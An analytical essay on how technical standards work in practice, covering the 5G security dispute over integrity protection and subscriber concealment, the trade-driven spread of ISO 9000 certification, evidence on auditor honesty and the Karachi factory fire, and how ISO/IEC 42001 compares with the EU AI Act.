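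An attack called aLTEr, known since 2018, used this method on 4G to send people to malicious websites. A second attack, IMP4GT, let the attacker impersonate a phone to the network and the network to the phone.

Integrity protection lets the receiver detect and reject messages that an attacker has altered or sent again. The sender puts the message, a secret key and a sequence number through an algorithm that produces a short tag, and attaches the tag. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the tags differ. An attacker without the key cannot produce the right tag for an altered message, and the sequence number exposes an old message sent again.

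### Concealing the subscriber

Every SIM card holds a permanent number that identifies the subscription. In 4G and earlier systems, a fake base station can request this number from a phone and receive it unencrypted, so whoever runs the station can track people. 5G introduced the Subscription Concealed Identifier (SUCI) to prevent this. *Protecting Subscriber Identifiers with Subscription Concealed Identifier (SUCI)*, a NIST paper by Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues (March 2026), describes how it works.

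The home operator creates a private key *h*, which it keeps, and a public key *H* = *hG*, which it puts on the SIM card. *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve, where multiplying a point by a private key is easy but recovering the key from the result is infeasible. Each time the phone needs to identify itself, it creates a new private key *e* and public key *E* = *eG*. It multiplies *H* by *e* to get a shared secret and derives two keys from it. It encrypts the subscriber's number with one key, makes an integrity tag with the other, and sends *E*, the encrypted number and the tag. The home operator multiplies *E* by *h*, which gives the same secret because *eH* and *hE* both equal *ehG*, and decrypts the number. An eavesdropper sees a different string each time and cannot link it to the subscriber.

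The country and operator codes stay readable, because other networks need them to route the request, so a foreign visitor may still stand out. The "null scheme" leaves a larger gap. If the operator selects it, or never puts a public key on the SIM, the phone sends a message in the SUCI format but with the subscriber's number in plain text. When Bartock and colleagues tried this on their test network, they could read the number directly from the message.

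### The 2020 dispute over full-speed protection

The Swedish equipment maker Ericsson explains that the first 5G specifications, Release 15, let phone makers support integrity protection of user data either at full speed or at only 64 kilobits a second. Heijligenberg, Knips and colleagues (2023), in *BigMac*, later measured about 18 megabytes a second on a commercial network, which is 2,250 times faster. At that speed, a phone with the minimum support could protect only a small fraction of its traffic.

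After IMP4GT was published in February 2020, the GSMA, the operators' trade association, asked 3GPP to close the gap. Rupprecht (2020), who had helped discover both attacks, warned that 3GPP should do so in Release 16, because phones built to a weaker rule would stay in use for years and later networks would have to accommodate them. A first attempt failed in March. In May, Deutsche Telekom asked 3GPP's security group to require phones to support integrity protection at their maximum speed.

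3GPP's *Minutes of UPIP discussion in SA3 #99* (2020) record that Qualcomm wanted the group to drop the proposal, while OPPO, a Chinese phone maker, preferred to add more permitted speeds between the minimum and the maximum. Samsung supported full-speed protection, but not as early as Release 16. Futurewei, Huawei's American research company, answered that the group had reluctantly accepted the limit two years earlier because of the devices then available, and that more permitted speeds would create many classes of phone with different security. Telecom Italia said it was struggling to understand why suppliers would not support what their customers wanted.

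Samsung also asked how the feature could stop the attacks if operators could disable it. Qualcomm argued that 3GPP would have to make its use compulsory too, as it had for signalling. Telecom Italia and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) replied that operators had always been free to leave encryption off, and that nobody took this as a reason to leave it out of phones. Both sides had a point, but the manufacturers were using the operators' freedom as a reason not to build the feature, while the operators wanted them to build something that operators would not promise to use.

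Qualcomm proposed an alternative that protected only the kinds of traffic the two attacks had exploited, which were the lookups that turn website names into addresses and the network's own error and test messages. It wanted these measures in a "normative" annex, which has the force of the standard. Huawei asked for an "informative" annex, which contains only advice. The NCSC agreed with Huawei because the measures stopped only some of the attacks and were easier to implement wrongly. Qualcomm gave way, although it said it would have accepted making the measures mandatory. The weaker remedy therefore became advice partly because supporters of the stronger one asked for that. Deutsche Telekom predicted that a patch with the word "should" attached "will not reach the customer".

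Samsung and OPPO then blocked Deutsche Telekom's proposal, and for a few weeks the standard had neither remedy in binding form.

Deutsche Telekom took the matter to 3GPP's plenary, the level above the security group. Rupprecht (2020) summarised the company's paper in *Decision on Mandatory Full-Rate Integrity Protection*. The operators AT&T, Telefónica and Vodafone backed the paper, as did Huawei, its chip subsidiary HiSilicon, and the American chip maker Broadcom. Deutsche Telekom said that phones could already protect data at full speed, and that suppliers who warned of slower connections had provided no figures despite several requests. It dismissed the informative annex because such annexes rarely lead to implementation and do not count towards compliance.

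The plenary sided with the operators in early July. 3GPP's *LS on mandatory support of full rate user plane integrity protection* (2020) announced that phones on "standalone" 5G, which has its own core network, would have to support full-speed integrity protection from Release 16, and that 3GPP would extend the requirement to other arrangements from Release 17. Rupprecht welcomed the decision in *5G with Mandatory Full-Rate Integrity Protection (to support)!* (2020) but pointed out that using the protection remained optional. He hoped operators would switch it on, since the GSMA's plenary had unanimously asked for it "regardless of the potential performance drawbacks".

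Chinese and American companies were on both sides, with Huawei and Broadcom supporting the change and OPPO and Qualcomm resisting it. The split between operators and suppliers was clearer. The NCSC's position is striking because it is part of GCHQ, which GSM engineers remember as having pressed for weaker encryption. The two positions are compatible, though, because integrity protection stops tampering but not eavesdropping.

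### What researchers measured in working networks

Nie and colleagues tested the three main Chinese operators' standalone 5G networks in Beijing. They used one Samsung Galaxy S20 with a SIM card from each operator, and recorded the phone's signalling for about an hour, three times a day for three days.

| Protection | Must operators use it? | Beijing operators using it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity protection of signalling | Yes | 3 of 3 |
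| New temporary identifier after registration | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| New temporary identifier after the network pages the phone | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| Encryption of signalling with the base station | No | 3 of 3 |
| Encryption of signalling with the core network | No | 1 of 3 |
| Encryption of user data | No | 1 of 3 |
| SUCI with real encryption | No | 0 of 3 |
| Integrity protection of user data | No | 0 of 3 |

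Nie and colleagues called the two networks that did not encrypt their core signalling "compliant but unsafe". Operators used the compulsory protections in six of nine cases and the optional ones in five of fifteen. This suggests that making a protection compulsory helps, although all three operators ignored one compulsory rule. They did not change a phone's temporary identifier, which stands in for its permanent one, when the standard required it, and this makes the phone easier to track.

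The result for integrity protection may not hold for newer phones. The Galaxy S20 went on sale before the Release 16 decision, so it may have supported integrity protection only up to 64 kilobits a second. The phone's age does not explain the missing encryption, because one of the three operators did encrypt user data on the same phone.

Paci and colleagues connected to three of Italy's four main operators and found that two offered only null encryption for core signalling. This shows that operators outside China also leave optional encryption off, but the evidence is mainly about 4G, so we can infer little from it about Italian 5G. Chlosta, Rupprecht and colleagues had reported similar problems earlier, in *LTE Security Disabled* (2019). They tested twelve 4G networks in five European countries and found four with faulty security settings, three of which failed to enforce both encryption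 and integrity protection.

In Spain, *European 5G Security in the Wild* (2023) covered two operators in six cities and found no standalone 5G. Both networks attached 5G radio to a 4G core, so phones sent their permanent numbers unencrypted, as they do on 4G. Eleftherakis, Otim and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Privacy in 5G Stand Alone Networks*, found SUCI working on standalone 5G in Spain. They tested three private networks from one large operator and reported the best result of the three, so their finding shows what the operator could do and may not represent what its ordinary customers got.

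*Fact-Checking 5G Security* (Lasierra, Ludant and colleagues, 2025) makes the widest comparison, using signalling collected in several cities in Spain, Germany, France, Canada and the United States. The North American networks complied almost completely with the 5G security standards. European networks did worse, as the Chinese ones had, and some full 5G networks lacked compulsory measures, including changing the temporary identifier after paging. These results are for selected networks and are not national averages. Even a network that complies almost completely may not protect the integrity of user data, because the standard doesn't require it to.

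SUCI seems to be spreading as operators build standalone networks. *5G-Shark* (Lasierra, Garcia-Aviles and colleagues, 2026) tested three large operators, two of which had standalone 5G in the area. The three devices that could connect to those two networks concealed the subscriber's number, except when a Galaxy S23 used an old SIM card on one network. On non-standalone 5G, every device tested revealed the number on all three operators' networks.

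They also found that concealing the permanent number may not be enough. One operator assigned temporary identifiers in nearly sequential order on its standalone network, so an observer could link 96% of a subscriber's consecutive registrations. On the other standalone network, an observer could link about half. The third operator, which had only non-standalone 5G there, chose identifiers at random, and an observer could link 7%.

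NIST's March 2026 paper confirms that SUCI is still optional for operators, although compliant phones and networks must support it. The SIM card must support it too, and SUCI gives no protection when a phone connects to 4G. In 2021, an advisory council to the US Federal Communications Commission recommended that American operators use SUCI with real encryption except for emergency calls from unknown devices. This nonbinding recommendation may have contributed to the better North American results, but five years later NIST was still urging operators to consider the risks of leaving SUCI off.

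### Cost, old equipment and rivalry

The main objection to integrity protection in 2020 was its performance overhead, which later measurements suggest is small for ordinary use. Heijligenberg and colleagues connected a recent phone to a laboratory 5G network and found that integrity protection added a small delay but caused no significant loss of speed. The algorithms ran at very different speeds when tested alone on a laptop processor, from 5 to 251 megabytes a second, but those differences disappeared on the phone. *Evaluation of Security-Induced Latency on 5G RAN Interfaces and User Plane Communication* (2026) reports that integrity protection alone was no faster than integrity protection with encryption, so operators that already check integrity gain no measurable speed by leaving out encryption.

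These tests don't prove that the manufacturers were wrong in 2020. Heijligenberg and colleagues tested phones built to Release 16, after the rule had changed, and at ordinary connection speeds rather than the highest 5G allows. They could not reliably measure the effect on battery life. Still, a supplier that expected a serious loss of speed could have given Deutsche Telekom an estimate.

Compatibility better explains the slow arrival of SUCI. An operator needs a standalone core and SIM cards that hold the operator's public key, and the Galaxy S23 revealed its number because its SIM card was old. But neither cost nor compatibility explains why two Beijing operators left user data unencrypted when a competitor in the same city encrypted it. Random temporary identifiers should not be hard to provide, since one operator provided them on the older type of network.

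Commercial rivalry probably made companies less willing to accept even a small loss of performance. Customers can compare download speeds but can't see whether a network checks the integrity of their data. *Rapporteur's minutes for UPIP in SA3 98bis-e* (Evans, 2020) record the April 2020 discussions, in which Philips called high data rates an important selling point of 5G and proposed a method of integrity protection with less overhead. China Mobile, Nokia and the chip maker Spreadtrum opposed it, partly because it required changes to lower layers of the radio system. Rivalry could also have worked in favour of security. If HiSilicon's and Broadcom's chips could already protect data at full speed, a strict rule would have burdened their competitors more than them, though neither company gave that as its reason.

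Ordinary commercial caution explains these gaps well enough, though someone who saw only the Beijing results could easily blame trade competition between countries. The Beijing operators were competing for customers at home, and the suppliers' recorded objections concerned processing power, timing and phone design. Company delegates might not have mentioned a government's trade aims in a technical meeting, so the minutes can't rule out such aims. One requirement also became stricter when the operators, who were large customers and understood the danger, got the 64-kilobit limit removed over the objections of major suppliers. The utilities that bought TETRA radios, by contrast, did not know there was anything to object to.

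Foreign markets influenced one part of the standard. Qualcomm told the security group that encryption had to remain optional because some countries forbid it in certain cases, while no such restriction applied to integrity protection. In the 1990s, engineers dealt with national restrictions by designing weaker ciphers for some buyers. 5G gives every country the same strong ciphers but lets operators turn encryption off.

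## Quality management: certificates for procedures instead of results

ISO 9000, the most widely adopted international standard, is a family of management-system standards for quality management, the routines an organisation uses to make its products come out as intended. Experts can measure the strength of even a weak 54-bit key, but ISO 9000 sets no comparable level. Organisations worldwide held nearly 777,000 ISO 9000 certificates by 2005, according to Clougherty and Grajek (2012), in *International Standards and International Trade*. The British government promoted this kind of standard to help exporters, and it then spread through trade to most of the world.

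### A British policy for exporters

The British Standards Institution (BSI) published BS 5750, the forerunner of ISO 9000, in 1979. Three years later, Margaret Thatcher's government took up standards as a way to revive British industry. In a written answer to Parliament in June 1982, the trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, argued that good standards would help firms reach the quality, reliability and safety that world markets increasingly demanded, and would cut costs by eliminating unnecessary variety (Hansard, 1982).

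Cockfield wanted the state to create the demand. Regulators and government buyers would rely more on standards and independent certification. Ministers would ask the nationalised industries to help and would consider giving certifiers official recognition, as accreditation does today. The White Paper *Standards, Quality and International Competitiveness* followed later that year. In a minute to Thatcher, *Standards, Quality and International Trade*, Cockfield warned that the White Paper would bring the changes they wanted only if nobody doubted the government's determination to use standards. According to Hansard, another minister told the Commons in November that regulatory bodies should in future refer to British standards as far as possible.

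Ministers therefore expected competition to raise quality. But in *A Standard Fit for Neo-Liberalism*, a history of ISO 9000's origins, Gibbon and Henriksen (2012) argue that the British standards of this period redefined quality as a matter of management practice, and so changed the terms on which British industry competed. They also argue that the standards' designers deliberately made them acceptable to managers, who believed that they alone should decide how to run their firms. Minimum performance levels would have overruled managers' decisions about individual products.

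An ISO committee based the first edition of ISO 9000, published in 1987, on the British standard BS 5750. About 6,000 BS 5750 certificates were already in use in Britain, so British firms had a head start. The European Community then built the new standard into its plan for a single market by 1992. To sell many kinds of product in that market, a manufacturer needs the CE mark, which indicates that the product meets European law. The Community offered several procedures for earning the mark and based most of them on ISO 9000. Products still had to meet the legal safety requirements, but firms with an ISO 9000 certificate found it easier to show that theirs did.

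### Why procedures spread across industries

*Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* (Guler, Guillén and Macpherson, 2002) describes how certification worked in the 1990s. The firm wrote a quality manual covering areas such as contracts, design, purchasing, production and inspection. An outside certifier checked the manual and whether staff followed it. The process took nine months to more than two years and cost an average of about $187,000. The certificate usually lasted three years, with regular audits during that time.

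The certifier compares the product with the firm's own specification or the one its customer ordered. A helmet maker in a country with no law on helmets could specify a peak deceleration of 400 g, far above the European limit of 250 g, and still earn a certificate if it consistently met that specification and kept the records to prove it. A rival whose helmets averaged 200 g could fail because its records were poor.

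Because ISO 9000 sets requirements for procedures instead of results, one text could serve many industries. A performance standard has to specify the property, the level and the test for each product, so a standard for helmets can't be used for boilers. A procedure for controlling documents or correcting faults can be used by manufacturers of either product, and by hospitals. ISO 9000 was first used mostly in manufacturing and later spread to information technology, education and health care. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI.

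Procedures are probably also easier to agree on. Unlike a foreign helmet test, a rule that every firm must write down its inspection routine does not force anyone to redesign a product. The cost of complying falls mostly on firms that keep few records, and small firms in poor countries seldom send delegates to standards meetings.

The approach also had good engineering reasons behind it. The early demand came from the energy, defence and telecoms equipment industries, according to Guler and colleagues. A buyer of missiles can't fire each one to test it, and an inspector may not see a bad weld inside a finished pressure vessel, so buyers in these industries have to know how the supplier works. They usually also write detailed specifications of their own, which set the levels that ISO 9000 leaves out, whereas a buyer who relies on the certificate alone has no such levels.

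### How trade spread the certificates

Britain's share of the world's certificates fell from 60% in September 1993 to 22% in December 1998, although its number of certificates more than doubled, according to counts from Guler and colleagues.

| Country | September 1993 | December 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 28,096 | 58,963 |
| United States | 2,059 | 24,987 |
| Germany | 1,534 | 24,055 |
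| Japan | 434 | 8,613 |
| China | 35 | 8,245 |
| Kenya | 0 | 416 |
| Vietnam | 0 | 29 |
| World | 46,571 | 271,847 |

To find out what drove this growth, Guler and colleagues analysed 85 countries from 1993 to 1998. They first measured how exposed each country was to certificates through its trading partners. For every partner, they squared its share of the country's trade and multiplied that by the partner's certificates in the previous year, then added up the results. Squaring gives extra weight to the partners a country trades with most. Based on Britain's 1993 certificate count, a country that did half its trade with Britain would score about 7,000 from Britain, while one that did a tenth would score about 280.

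This exposure strongly predicted new certificates. The estimate implies that a country with 10% more exposure would have about 7% more certificates the next year. Countries also tended to follow others that traded in the same kinds of goods, even if they sold to different customers, but that effect was about a fifth as large. Countries had more certificates when government spending and foreign investment made up a larger share of their economies, probably because governments and multinational companies demanded certificates from suppliers. How much a country's researchers published on engineering and quality made no significant difference in the main analysis.

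Most firms therefore seem to have sought certificates because customers wanted them or competitors had them. The evidence for the influence of customers is stronger. When Guler and colleagues repeated the analysis with a simpler type of regression, the effect of trading partners remained, but the effects of competitors and government spending were no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to the simpler method, which is poorly suited to count data.

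Evidence from individual firms supports this. *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* (Corbett, 2006) tested a common account of how the standard spread. In this account, European firms adopted it first and then required it of their suppliers, including those abroad, and firms in the suppliers' countries that did not export to Europe later adopted it too. Corbett tested four conditions the account depends on, using a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries. The results were consistent with supply chains having caused part of the spread. *A Spatiotemporal Analysis of the Global Diffusion of ISO 9000* (Albuquerque, Bronnenberg and Corbett, 2007) studied 56 countries over nine years and concluded that the standard had spread mainly between neighbouring countries and between trading partners.

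Guler and colleagues cite a 1991 survey in which more than half of the large firms polled in five European countries required certified supplies.

### Who gained trade and who lost it

Clougherty and Grajek examined trade among 91 countries in 1995, 2000 and 2005. Countries may acquire certificates because they trade a lot, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the certificates' effect on trade. To avoid this, they estimated each country's ISO 9000 adoption from its adoption of ISO 14000, a similar standard for environmental management. The same national institutions support both standards, but Clougherty and Grajek argue that ISO 14000 adoption depends mainly on a country's own environmental policy and not on its exports.

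That assumption is plausible but not certain, because foreign buyers could ask for ISO 14000 too. Albuquerque and colleagues give it some support, since they found that ISO 14000 spread mainly between countries that were close geographically or culturally, and that trade was not one of the main channels.

Clougherty and Grajek illustrate their results by estimating what would happen if Australia had 10% more certificates than it did in 2005.

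| Trading partner | Australia's exports to it | Its exports to Australia |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +1.6% | +1.0% |
| United States | +1.0% | +0.4% |
| Mexico | +0.4% | −0.3% |
| Guatemala | −0.6% | −1.2% |

Two countries with many certificates trade more with each other, perhaps because the shared standard makes it easier for their firms to do business. A country with few certificates can lose sales when the countries it exports to adopt the standard. About half the countries in the sample exported less, on average, when their trading partners gained certificates. These were developing countries or countries moving from communism to a market economy. World trade as a whole still rose, and 22 of the 30 countries whose exports gained most were European.

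ISO 9000 became a barrier to some exporters, although no government had to ban or even test their products. An uncertified factory in Guatemala could lose an order to a certified competitor whose goods were worse. Clougherty and Grajek find some support for the suspicion that Europe used the standard to favour its own firms. Their results show who benefited, but the same pattern would have appeared if European firms had simply adopted the standard first.

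### What a buyer can learn from a certificate

A buyer wants to know whether certified suppliers are better than others. A government that promotes certification needs to know something else, which is whether certification makes suppliers better. The two questions can have different answers because good firms may be more willing to apply:

gap between certified and uncertified firms = effect of certification + difference that would have existed anyway

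If the second term accounts for the whole gap, the certificate is still useful to the buyer, just as a degree can help an employer find able people even if the course taught them little. But a government that pushed every firm to get certified would gain nothing, and the buyer would lose a way to tell firms apart.

ISO 9000 has a mixed record. Guler and colleagues reviewed earlier studies, some of which linked certification to better supplier relations and overall quality, while others detected no improvement in customer satisfaction or operating performance. *Symbolic adoption of ISO 9000 in small and medium-sized enterprises* (Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral, 2015) helps to explain why. It draws on 65 in-depth interviews with general managers, middle managers and employees at eight Spanish firms that had long been certified. The firms tended to adopt the standard symbolically, and staff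 did not work the way the documents described. Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral also compare the certificate to an academic degree, because holders of the same qualification differ so much.

They attribute this more to circumstances inside each firm than to outside pressure, which counts against the idea that customers' demands for certificates make them hollow. *Internalization of ISO 9000* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, 2011) reports the same number of interviews, along with 139 consultations in the field and 240 documents. The two papers probably describe the same fieldwork and should count as one piece of evidence. Eight firms are enough to show how symbolic adoption works, but not how common it is, and interviews can't establish whether the firms' products got better or worse.

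Workplace safety is a better test because a government agency counts the injuries. OHSAS 18001, a management-system standard for occupational health and safety that later became the basis for ISO 45001, set no maximum number of accidents. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) links certification records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certifiers to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' injury data for individual workplaces.

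Viswanathan and colleagues found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, and that certification reduced them further. To isolate the effect of certification, they matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had been about equally likely to apply, and compared how the two groups changed over time. In an invented example, both groups start with 10 cases a year, and the certified group falls to 7.2 while the other falls to 9. The fall to 9 would probably have happened anyway, so the effect of certification is only the difference between 9 and 7.2, which is 20%. Their actual estimate was also 20% for all cases, and 24% for cases in which the worker had to change jobs or take on restricted duties.

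This is good evidence that a procedural standard can reduce harm, but it doesn't come from an experiment. A company might apply for certification in the same year that it hires a capable safety manager or buys safer machines, and the comparison would attribute the whole drop in injuries to the certificate. Employers also compile the injury records themselves. Certifiers have an interest in the result, and Bureau Veritas uses it to promote its services in *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace*, but certifiers did not supply the injury figures.

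The Spanish and American findings are compatible, because an average improvement of 20% leaves room for many workplaces where the certificate changed nothing. *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters* (Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues, 2022) found this kind of variation in a survey of 4,202 Danish workplaces, which covered both safety procedures and practical preventive work. Certified workplaces scored higher on both, on average. But a small group of them made considerably less effort than uncertified workplaces, and another small group had plenty of procedures but little prevention, which could be a sign of window dressing. The workplaces reported on themselves, so if anything the survey may understate the problem. A buyer comparing a thousand suppliers could reasonably use the certificate as a rough guide, but a buyer with a single supplier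 would still need to inspect the factory.

### When the client chooses and pays the certifier

A firm that wants a certificate usually chooses and pays the certifier, so a certifier that refuses may lose the client. A strict certifier also takes longer and charges more, which puts it at a further disadvantage. A lenient certifier can lose its reputation with customers and its approval from the accreditation body, but only if someone discovers the leniency.

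Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when auditors are paid differently. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute must hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and water, and reports to the regulator. The rules looked strict, since auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports.

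Audit prices were low enough to suggest that many auditors were not doing the work. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the sample, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Plants reported paying about 24,000 on average for an audit, and people in the industry said that plants could buy a report for as little as 10,000.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. Half of them, chosen at random, continued as before. For the other half, the researchers made these changes:

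- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, whatever the readings were.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The less accurate half earned 35,000 or 40,000 rupees an audit, and the more accurate half earned 52,500.

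Near the end of the study, the colleges also took unannounced readings at plants under the old system, so Duflo and colleagues could compare both groups' audit reports with independent measurements. The clearest sign that auditors had invented numbers was in the readings for airborne particles. An auditor who makes up a number has reason to choose one just under the legal limit, because it passes without looking suspiciously good.

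| | Auditors' readings at 75–100% of the limit | Repeat readings at 75–100% of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particle limit, but only 41% of the repeat readings did. Across all pollutants, auditors reported that about 85% of readings met the limit, compared with about 56% of the repeat readings. The reform cut that 29-point gap to about 5 points.

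Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher readings under the reformed one, so differences in honesty between firms can't explain the gap. Pollution itself also fell. About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured it again and found a drop of 0.21 standard deviations at the plants in the reformed system, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the study, about a tenth of the plants had their utilities cut off at least once.

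The trial tested all the changes together, so it does not show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes work better together. Without repeat checks, auditors can accept higher pay without doing better audits, and repeat checks achieve less if plants can still choose the auditor with the most lenient reputation. The results come from one Indian state and may not apply elsewhere.

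The trial's result is worse news for management-system standards, because false reports would be harder to prove under them. Gujarat's auditors had to measure a number and compare it with a limit, and a second team could repeat the measurement. An auditor who certifies procedures has to judge whether a firm really follows its manual, and a second auditor might honestly disagree.

### The Ali Enterprises fire

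On 11 September 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, killed at least 262 workers. Three weeks earlier the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions. The New York Times' *Certified Safe, a Factory in Karachi Still Quickly Burned* (2012) reconstructed how the factory got the certificate.

Unlike ISO 9000, SA8000 sets basic requirements in eight areas, including health and safety, wages and child labour. Social Accountability International, the American non-profit organisation that developed it, leaves factory inspections to certifiers licensed by its accreditation affiliate. One of these certifiers, the Italian company RINA, left its Pakistani operations to a local firm, RI&CA. That firm inspected Ali Enterprises between 25 June and 5 July, and RINA issued the certificate on 20 August. According to industry officials, RINA never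 sent its own staff to Karachi.

Another inspector, Abdulrauf Shaikh, had visited the factory for a European clothing company in 2010, 2011 and July 2012, and found a locked fire exit each time. Shaikh recalled that when he raised the problems with the owners, they replied that they had SA8000 certification and did not care whether he passed them. Survivors of the fire described locked emergency exits and barred windows.

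RINA (2018) maintains that the factory complied with the standard at the time of the audit and that conditions changed before the fire. Shaikh's visits make this hard to believe about the exits, unless managers unlocked them for the auditors. That is possible, since a stitching supervisor told The New York Times that managers put up first-aid boxes before inspections and removed them afterwards. RINA says it cannot release the audit report for legal reasons, so outsiders can't establish whether the auditors missed the locked exit, ignored it or found it open.

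Pakistan's export policy gave factories another reason to seek easy certification. From 2007, to promote the clothing industry, the Commerce Ministry offered firms up to 400,000 rupees, about $4,100, towards the cost of SA8000 certification. It paid the full amount only if the factory passed. In 2011 Social Accountability International advised the three certifiers working in Pakistan to stop accepting the subsidy unless they could demonstrate their impartiality. Two of them stopped, but RINA's partner, RI&CA, kept accepting it. Between 2007 and 2012 its inspections led to 118 certificates, while Bureau Veritas, a larger firm, had awarded 46 over a period twice as long. English monitors who checked on inspectors in Pakistan had found RI&CA's numbers suspicious and passed on their concerns before the fire.

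This evidence shows that an export-promotion scheme weakened the test without changing the safety requirement, though it does not prove that Ali Enterprises got its certificate because of the subsidy. The ministry did not ask anyone to relax the rules on fire exits. To promote both exports and safe factories, it could have paid for the inspection whatever the result, so that nobody would have lost money by failing a factory.

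The certifier, RINA, faced modest consequences. Social Accountability International barred it from issuing further SA8000 certificates in Pakistan, and RINA says the accreditation body later revised the standard, especially on fire safety. In 2018 survivors and labour groups filed a complaint in Italy under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. The mediators proposed that RINA pay $400,000 to those affected. Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour-rights group that supported the complaint, reports in *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* that the complainants accepted in March 2020 and RINA refused.

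### When a certificate carried safety information

The American injury study and the Gujarat trial seem to conflict, since clients normally pay the certifier under OHSAS 18001 too. The most likely explanation is that the firms differ in how much of the harm they bear themselves. An American employer bears part of the cost of an injury through insurance premiums and lost working time, so it has its own reasons to want the procedures to work. Most of the harm from a textile plant's pollution falls on its neighbours, and a false report saves the plant money. No study has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the evidence. If it is right, procedural certificates should be more reliable for harms that a firm suffers itself than for those it causes to others.

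Both countries had outside measurements of results. The Bureau of Labor Statistics collected injury figures whether or not a workplace had a certificate, so researchers could check whether certified workplaces were safer. Measurements by Gujarat's engineering colleges made the same kind of check possible for pollution. ISO 9000 is much harder to check because each firm works to its own specification, which leaves no common result to compare across certified firms.

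Firms' reasons for seeking certification probably mattered as well. An OHSAS 18001 certificate was informative partly because safer workplaces were more likely to apply for one. It becomes less informative when a large customer demands certificates from every supplier or a ministry pays for them, because firms with no interest in safety then apply too. Trade pressure can therefore make certificates more common but less informative, even if the certifiers stay honest.

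Even the favourable evidence is about frequent harms. Viswanathan and colleagues could detect a 20% reduction because injuries and illnesses happen often enough to count. A factory can keep a fire exit locked for years without an accident, so the danger won't show in its injury record. Their result gives little reason to expect certification to make a disaster like the one in Karachi less likely.

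## AI management standards and the European AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work, much as ISO 9000 does for quality. The European Union's AI Act regulates the AI systems themselves. The European Commission decided that following ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough to show compliance with the Act, so a European committee had to write new standards. The first came out in July 2026, days after a law took effect that postponed the rules the standard supports.

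### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow a cycle known as plan-do-check-act.

| Clause | Stage | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Plan | Decide which activities and AI systems the management system covers |
| 5. Leadership | Plan | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| 6. Planning | Plan | Assess risks and impacts, choose controls and set objectives |
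| 7. Support | Do | Provide staff, training and documents |
| 8. Operation | Do | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Check | Measure results, audit itself and report to management |
| 10. Improvement | Act | Correct failures and prevent them from recurring |

Most of the safety content is in clause 6. The organisation decides how much risk it will accept, identifies the risks of its AI systems and chooses how to deal with each one. It then compares its choices with 38 controls in an annex and must justify leaving any out. The controls come under nine objectives (Dhiman, 2026, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*) and cover subjects such as data, testing, record-keeping and relations with suppliers. Another annex lists sources of risk, including models whose accuracy drifts over time.

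ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an organisation to assess the impact of systems that could seriously affect individuals, groups or society. This makes it more protective than ISO 9000, which is mainly concerned with the customer. The organisation therefore has to consider the people its system judges or monitors, but it still decides whether the effects on them are acceptable.

The company therefore sets three of the four parts of a safety requirement: the properties its systems should have, the level of risk it will tolerate and the tests it will run. The standard supplies the fourth, a mild consequence for failure. If auditors find that the company has not followed its own procedures, it must correct the fault or risk losing its certificate, but it can keep selling the system either way.

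### Who certifies AI developers

A certificate usually lasts three years, with an audit each year. National accreditation bodies check that certifiers are competent. Since 2025 they have had a standard for this, ISO/IEC 42006, which adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for auditing management systems, such as that auditors know enough about AI to judge a company's controls. This should keep out certifiers who know nothing about the technology, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier, as with ISO 9000.

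In January 2025 the AI developer Anthropic announced that it had received a certificate from Schellman, an American audit firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. Anthropic described the certificate as independent validation of its framework for identifying, assessing and reducing AI risks. That description is fair as long as readers understand that the validation covers the framework and not how any model performed in a test. Roberts and Ziosi name Anthropic and the Indian software company Infosys as early users of the standard.

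Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain why this distinction matters more for AI than for information security, which has long used a similar management standard, ISO 27001. A model can respond differently to prompts or conditions that nobody covered during certification. Developers also release new models far more often than every three years, and a new model can go on sale between audits under the same certificate. The auditor may later check whether the company followed its release procedure, but customers will already be using the model.

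### What the AI Act requires instead

The AI Act puts the strictest of its ordinary requirements on "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components in products such as medical devices, and others have uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs, inform the organisations that use it and make human oversight possible. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure. Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, but this is only one of its obligations.

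| Part of the requirement | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Objectives the company chooses | Protection of health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Level | Risk criteria the company sets | "Acceptable" remaining risk and "appropriate" accuracy, robustness and security |
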